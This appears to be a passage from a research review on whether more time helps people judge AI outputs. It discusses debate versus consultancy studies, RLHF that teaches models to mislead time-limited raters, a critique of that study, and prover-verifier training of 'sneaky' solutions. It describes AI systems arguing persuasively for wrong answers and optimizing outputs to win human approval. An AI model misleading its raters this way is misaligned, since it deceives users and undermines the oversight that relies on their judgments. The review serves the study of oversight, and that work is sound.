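Judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies, even though the debates were only 68% as long and judges saw less of the story. A consultant who argues for a wrong answer can quote at length and still leave out the decisive passage, but in a debate the opponent has a reason to quote it. Judges accepted the wrong answer in 40% of the consultancies in which the consultant argued for it. This implies they were right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer.

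Judges in consultancy scored lower on average than they would have by answering 50% at the start. Deductions for extra rounds account for roughly 0.2 of the loss. The rest comes mainly from overconfidence, because the scoring rule penalises confident errors heavily. A judge who is always 95% sure and is right 74% of the time scores −1.18 before any deductions.

Michael and colleagues also calculated how much judges learned per round. In debates, log₂(p) rose by an average of 0.09 per round, more than the 0.05 deducted from the judge's score for each round. In consultancies it rose by only 0.01, so the average round lowered the judge's score. These averages don't show whether judges learned less from later rounds than from earlier ones.

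How often judges were misled depended a lot on the consultant's skill. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges accepted its wrong answers only 13% of the time. Michael and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4 being much worse than people at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer.

### Stopping early and failing to find the evidence

Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of the judges' errors, about 25 in consultancy and 25 in debate. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. Judges stopped after a single round in 8% of the mistaken consultancies and 25% of the mistaken debates. In another 4% of these consultancies and 8% of these debates, they ended the session as soon as they changed their minds, so nobody could respond to their new reasoning.

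These percentages don't show how many errors another round would have prevented, because judges may also have stopped after one round in many of the sessions they judged correctly. Comparing short sessions with long ones wouldn't show this either, because judges chose when to stop.

Another round with a dishonest consultant helps more if the judge can influence which evidence appears. In feedback sessions, participants advised judges to ask for the text around a quotation, or for passages from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned. A dishonest consultant can deny that the story contains evidence for the other answer, but has less control over a passage the judge picks.

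### More persuasive consultants and longer sessions

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI consultants and debaters for the same kind of question. To make them more persuasive, the researchers had one model write up to 32 versions of each argument and a second model choose the version most likely to convince a judge. This process optimized the arguments for persuasion without retraining the model that wrote them.

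When an AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, was the judge, more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Choosing among more versions of their arguments helped consultants who argued for wrong answers more than those who argued for right ones. In debates, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate.

In their main test with human judges, Khan and colleagues used the best of 16 versions of each argument, and 21 people made 953 judgments. The judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. They had failed to draw out key evidence in 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, an even larger share than with human consultants.

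Asking their own questions did not help these judges. In some three-round sessions they questioned the consultant or debaters, and in others they only read a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate in both kinds of debate, and saw no significant difference between the two kinds of consultancy. Combining several people's verdicts did raise accuracy, by up to 10 points.

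Khan and colleagues varied the length of sessions from one to six rounds, but only with AI judges. Extra rounds made the judges more accurate in consultancy but not in debate. Consultants became less convincing as the questioning continued, whether they argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Overall accuracy still rose, so the drop must have been larger for those who argued for wrong answers. This suggests that longer questioning can help against a persuasive source, at least when the judge is an AI that doesn't get tired or bored.

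A preliminary experiment with human judges used some arguments of 80 to 110 words and others of 300 to 350. In all such experiments with GPT-4 models, accuracy in debates that people only read stayed between 86% and 92%, so argument length is unlikely to have had a large effect.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the stories had no prior reason to favour either answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose claims about COVID-19 because many people have strong views about it. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each judge decided whether a claim was true, spent three rounds with either one AI consultant or two AI debaters, and then decided again. The consultant was about equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong verdict. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

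Judges' accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%, and rose after debate, from 63.2% to 70.1%. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among judges with mainstream views but rose from 59% to 64% among sceptics.

Judges' overall accuracy changes little after consultancy because two large changes mostly cancel out. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge. Combining these results gives judges' accuracy when the consultant was right and when the consultant was wrong.

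| Judges | Right consultant: before | Right consultant: after | Wrong consultant: before | Wrong consultant: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 84% | 61% | 37% |
| Mainstream views | 63% | 86% | 64% | 29% |
| Sceptical views | 61% | 82% | 58% | 47% |

Judges agreed with 39% of the wrong consultants' positions before the conversation and 63% after it. The benefit from right consultants and the harm from wrong ones almost cancelled out.

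Many judges changed sides when a consultant disagreed with them, though some resisted, which Rahman and colleagues suggest was a common reaction. When the consultant was right, 75% of judges switched to the right verdict, but 51% gave up a right verdict when the consultant was wrong. Among judges with mainstream views, that second figure was 61%.

The fall was larger among mainstream judges because wrong consultants often persuaded them. These judges may have been more willing to trust an adviser who cited scientific papers, though the experiment didn't test this. The difference between the groups may be due to chance, since a test of whether the effects of consultancy and debate depended on the judge's views was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

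Conversation also raised confidence in wrong verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 100, mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session became about 20 points more confident after consultancy and about 10 points after debate.

### Other sources and the adviser's own words

These experiments suggest that how judges use extra time may matter more than how much they have. The people who researched without an AI answer reached 73% accuracy in about 20 minutes per question, on subjects where people without help do only slightly better than chance. Judges of COVID-19 claims were no more accurate after eleven minutes with a single AI consultant than before. In consultancy, the adviser chooses which evidence to present, so a longer conversation can mean the judge sees more evidence the adviser has selected.

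Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied what AI judges could read. The judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. A quotation comes from the story even when a persuasive adviser has chosen it. Quotations also helped hurried readers in Parrish and colleagues' experiments, while arguments added nothing.

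The comparison between research and consultancy is loose, because the experiments used different questions and different people. The judges also had different reasons to trust their advisers, since accepting every answer would have given 75% accuracy with GPT-4 in the research experiment but only about 50% with the consultants. None of these teams randomly gave some human judges more time or more rounds than others, so the results can't show how accuracy changes with each extra minute.

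Access to other sources is also not enough if judges use them mainly to confirm an answer they have already seen. Recchia and colleagues' participants had both GPT-4's answer and the web, but did no better than people who had only the web. They might have caught more errors by researching each question before reading GPT-4's answer. If people working alone are right 73% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree with 73% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones. The first figure would probably be lower in practice, because questions that mislead an AI may mislead people too. Each disagreement would then need a further check to find out whether the person or the AI was wrong.

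## Raters judging a model trained on human approval

In experiments on consultancy, researchers tell an expert or an AI which answer to defend. During RLHF, a model may learn to defend wrong answers without being told to, if doing so wins approval. Wen and colleagues tested this by having people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. They used only one time limit per task, so their results show how much more raters missed after training but not whether extra time would have helped.

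### Three rewards and two groups of raters

In the reading task, raters had three minutes to judge a small language model's answer to a QuALITY question and its argument for the answer. In the other task, they had ten minutes to judge a Python program written by a model of similar size.

Before RLHF, both models had only imitated examples. The wrong programs from this stage were honest mistakes, but this is less clear for the wrong arguments, because the model that wrote them had learned from participants in Michael and colleagues' experiment, many of whom had been trying to persuade a judge.

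Wen and colleagues then ran RLHF with three rewards. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' responses. For programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

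Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, which they could run on their own inputs. They earned between $1 and $9, depending on accuracy and confidence. During practice, the team had dropped 10 of the 45 readers it first hired, including some who blindly agreed with the model, so the remaining readers were probably harder to mislead than average.

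Raters did not know which version of a model had produced an output, and never judged the same question twice. They gave their confidence that each output was right, and the team counted any figure above 50% as acceptance.

### More errors without less effort

| | Reading, reward from judges' verdicts | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
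| False positive rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were wrong, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All verdicts that were wrong, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Change in share of outputs accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The models hardly became more accurate. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so a harder set of questions can't explain the increase. Most individual raters made more errors judging the models after RLHF, though the result for programs rests on just ten people (p = 0.049).

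A general readiness to accept more outputs probably does not explain these errors, because it would also have led raters to reject noticeably fewer right outputs. If a model's accuracy stays the same, each newly accepted wrong output adds one error and one acceptance, while each newly rejected right output adds one error and removes one acceptance. For programs, errors and acceptances rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the new errors were wrong programs that raters accepted. With the Chatbot Arena reward, raters accepted about 8 more wrong answers per 100 outputs and rejected only 1 fewer right one. With the other reading reward, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers and rejected 5 more right ones.

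Lower effort doesn't explain the errors either. Readers used the full three minutes before and after RLHF. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The team also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. The false positive rate rose much less than it had after training on approval. The reading model trained this way often gave unconvincing arguments that left raters unsure. The larger increases therefore seem to come from rewarding approval, not from additional training itself.

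### What three minutes allows

Reading a whole story would take about 18 minutes, so in three minutes a rater can read about a sixth of it, or less after reading the question and the model's argument. Since the readers used all their time, many would probably have continued if they could. Parrish and colleagues' judges, by contrast, often stopped before their limit.

The results at three minutes are compatible with very different results at thirty minutes. Suppose raters with unlimited time would catch 90% of the errors the reading model made before RLHF. The table extends the false positive rates from the first column of results above, using the evidence model for the last row and the search model for the others.

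| Illustrative false positive rate | 3 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 41% | 10% | 10% |
| After RLHF, if flaws only take longer to find | 65% | 18% | 11% |
| After RLHF, if raters can find fewer of the flaws | 65% | 47% | 47% |
| After RLHF, if the arguments mislead on balance | 65% | 81% | 89% |

At 30 minutes, the gap between the two versions could be 1 point, 37 points or 79 points.

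The rewards used in training give some reason to expect that more time would help raters with the reading task. The first reward model was trained on verdicts from people who could not see the story. Training could therefore favour arguments that sound right to someone without the story, but it could not directly favour errors that are hard to catch by checking the story. A rater who has the story and time to read it can make a check that played no part in the reward.

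For programs, the benefit of extra time would depend more on how raters used it. A rater who worked out unusual cases to test would have a better chance of finding a subtle error than one who wrote more simple tests. Requiring raters to test unusual cases could therefore help more than extending the time limit.

### Shortened stories and a failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the model was trained without most of the information needed to answer the reading questions. During RLHF, it saw only the first part of each story, less than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to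 answer the question. The reward model saw none of the story and could not check an answer against it, so the model being trained could do little to raise its score except make its arguments sound better.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the training for the version with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full text of the story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. They saw no sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is calculated.

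They also shortened the stories again while keeping the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they still saw no reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy fell. The missing text alone therefore doesn't explain the original pattern. Their definition also excludes cases where a model's arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays the same. Checking for that would have required human raters, and they did not repeat the human study.

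The problems with the programming task seem less serious. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But most descriptions were complete, and the reward depended on what the programs did when they ran.

Jiaxin Wen, the first author of the original study, told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model didn't have access to the story because the human judges in earlier work didn't either. His team said it had withheld this information deliberately, arguing that raters with little time can't check a long text either and that many developers also shorten texts to save computing power. The team added that it had neither told the model to deceive anyone nor explicitly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier judges had other help, such as software that verified quotations,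 and that the original paper never described these limits as part of its design.

The reply justifies treating the experiment as a reasonable simulation of RLHF with badly informed raters, but not calling the training standard. Developers who give both models the full text may get a large improvement in accuracy instead. The human results still hold despite the critique, because real people did accept more of the wrong outputs after this training. The critique also doesn't contradict the claim that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

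Nobody knows whether the wrong answers that remain after the repaired training are more convincing. Even if they are, raters might accept fewer wrong answers in total. At the original false positive rates, raters would accept 24 wrong answers per 100 outputs before the repaired training (47% of 51) and 20 after it (70% of 28).

Despite its flaws, the training produced wrong answers that are useful for studying rating time. It gave the reading model little opportunity to become more accurate, so these answers are an unusually clear example of outputs optimized to persuade. They may also be easier to expose than the errors of a model trained by someone who could check the story.

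### Confident wording and missed facts

Training on approval could also make a model sound more confident. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording hides factual errors. The researchers gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously, and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. They then carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

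| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, but crowd workers marked fewer there. Crowd workers marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers and at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so the two sets differed in more than tone.

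The workers may have noticed more errors than the table suggests. In an earlier experiment with a similar setup, Hosking and colleagues combined four people's answers by majority, counting a tie as half. If each person independently noticed 30% of the errors, the measured rate would be only 22%.

The instructions told workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the pay left little time for it. Workers received £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median earnings exceeded £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than 2 minutes and 46 seconds. They had to consider seven kinds of error in each answer, which left about 12 seconds for each judgment, so they would often have had to rely on how an answer sounded.

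The comparison with the researchers doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the researchers had also designed the experiment and may have known more and cared more about the result. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. Even so, a confident tone would probably affect workers less if they had time to check each claim against a source such as an encyclopaedia.

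These models sounded assertive because they were instructed to, not because training had rewarded it. The evidence that RLHF has the same effect is preliminary. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere models whose answers people rated equally good, but the companies' methods differ in other ways that could explain this. Across all the models, people gave higher quality scores to more assertive answers (r = 0.68), so training on such scores could plausibly increase assertiveness.

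### The closest experiments so far

A search found no human studies from 2025 or 2026 that varied rating time on outputs from models trained on human approval, although it may have missed some. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied time but not how the AI had been trained. It reports that people with sufficient time evaluated sources better than people with too little. Among those with sufficient time, people who could use an AI throughout scored 34% on judging trustworthiness, against 44% for people without one. Extra time may therefore help less when people spend it with an AI, though the researchers urge caution about such small differences.

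*RLHS* (2025) instead compared two versions of a model, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback that included some of the later consequences of its advice. In a marketplace task, people were slightly more satisfied at first with the version trained on immediate feedback. A rater can't discover those consequences by reading the advice for longer, because they become known only later.

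In the nearest precedent, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained one model to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. The model earned a reward in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced a smaller AI model, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The smaller model learned from both kinds, so the sneaky solutions had to become harder to detect over successive rounds.

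People then had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately, though the second result comes from a pilot that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. GPT-4 rated most steps in the later sneaky solutions as more valid than in earlier ones, but the worst step was still plainly wrong. A single flaw among sound steps should take longer to find, but a rater who checks every line of a short solution may still find it, which a longer time limit would have tested.

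Kirchner and colleagues also found that a model's solutions can become hard to check even when it isn't rewarded for convincing people. When they trained one only to reach correct answers, its solutions became longer and eventually unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. Researchers comparing outputs from before and after RLHF therefore need a third group of outputs, from a model trained only on correctness. Otherwise, they could blame training on human approval for errors that raters missed only because the outputs were hard to read.

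### The missing experiment

Researchers could randomly assign both the time limit and the procedure to test whether added effort helps equally against ordinary mistakes and errors optimized for human approval. Raters would judge outputs from the same model before RLHF, after RLHF and after training on correctness alone. The model and the reward model should both see the full stories. Raters should also judge correct answers, so that researchers can measure how many each procedure leads them to reject.

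Matching the errors for difficulty would be the hardest part. Using wrong answers to the same questions keeps the stories and questions the same, but the arguments may still contain different flaws. The researchers could also choose sets of honest and optimized errors that raters miss equally often in three minutes. This would remove the difference that Wen and colleagues found and show whether extra time reduces both miss rates equally. New raters would have to confirm that the sets match, because when errors are selected for a high miss rate, part of that rate is due to chance.

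After each verdict, the researchers could point out the flaw and ask whether the rater now recognises it. Raters who recognise it had missed a subtle error, while those who don't may lack the knowledge to judge it. People may also agree with a false objection, so the researchers would need to check for this by raising some invented objections to correct answers.

Time limits of 3, 10 and 30 minutes would range from enough time to search a story to enough time to read all of it. Hourly pay with a bonus for accuracy would remove the financial reason to stop early. Within each limit, one group of raters could judge however they liked. A second group could quote the passage that counts most against the model's answer, whether or not they accept the answer, and a third could answer the question from the story before seeing the model's argument. Using the same limits for every procedure would let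 the researchers tell whether a procedure improves judgment or only makes people take longer.

Such an experiment would be expensive but feasible. A smaller version with only two kinds of error and two time limits, 3 and 30 minutes, would have four groups. With 200 independent judgments of wrong answers in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point change in the gap between the two kinds of error. In the illustrative table above, the 24-point gap would shrink by 23 points if flaws only took longer to find. With an equal number of right answers, raters would make 1,600 judgments and work for up to 440 hours, about three times as long as in the human study by Wen and colleagues. At $30 an hour, this would cost about $13,000. The third kind of output, the middle time limit and the extra procedures would add to the cost, as would repeated judgments by the same people, which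 provide less information than independent ones.

If developers planned to train a model on the longer ratings, the study would need a second stage. In the first stage, raters with 30 minutes would judge a model trained on quicker or less informed ratings. But a model trained on 30-minute ratings can learn to produce the errors that people still miss after 30 minutes. The researchers would therefore have to train a new model on the longer ratings and have new raters judge its errors, some with 30 minutes and others with an hour.
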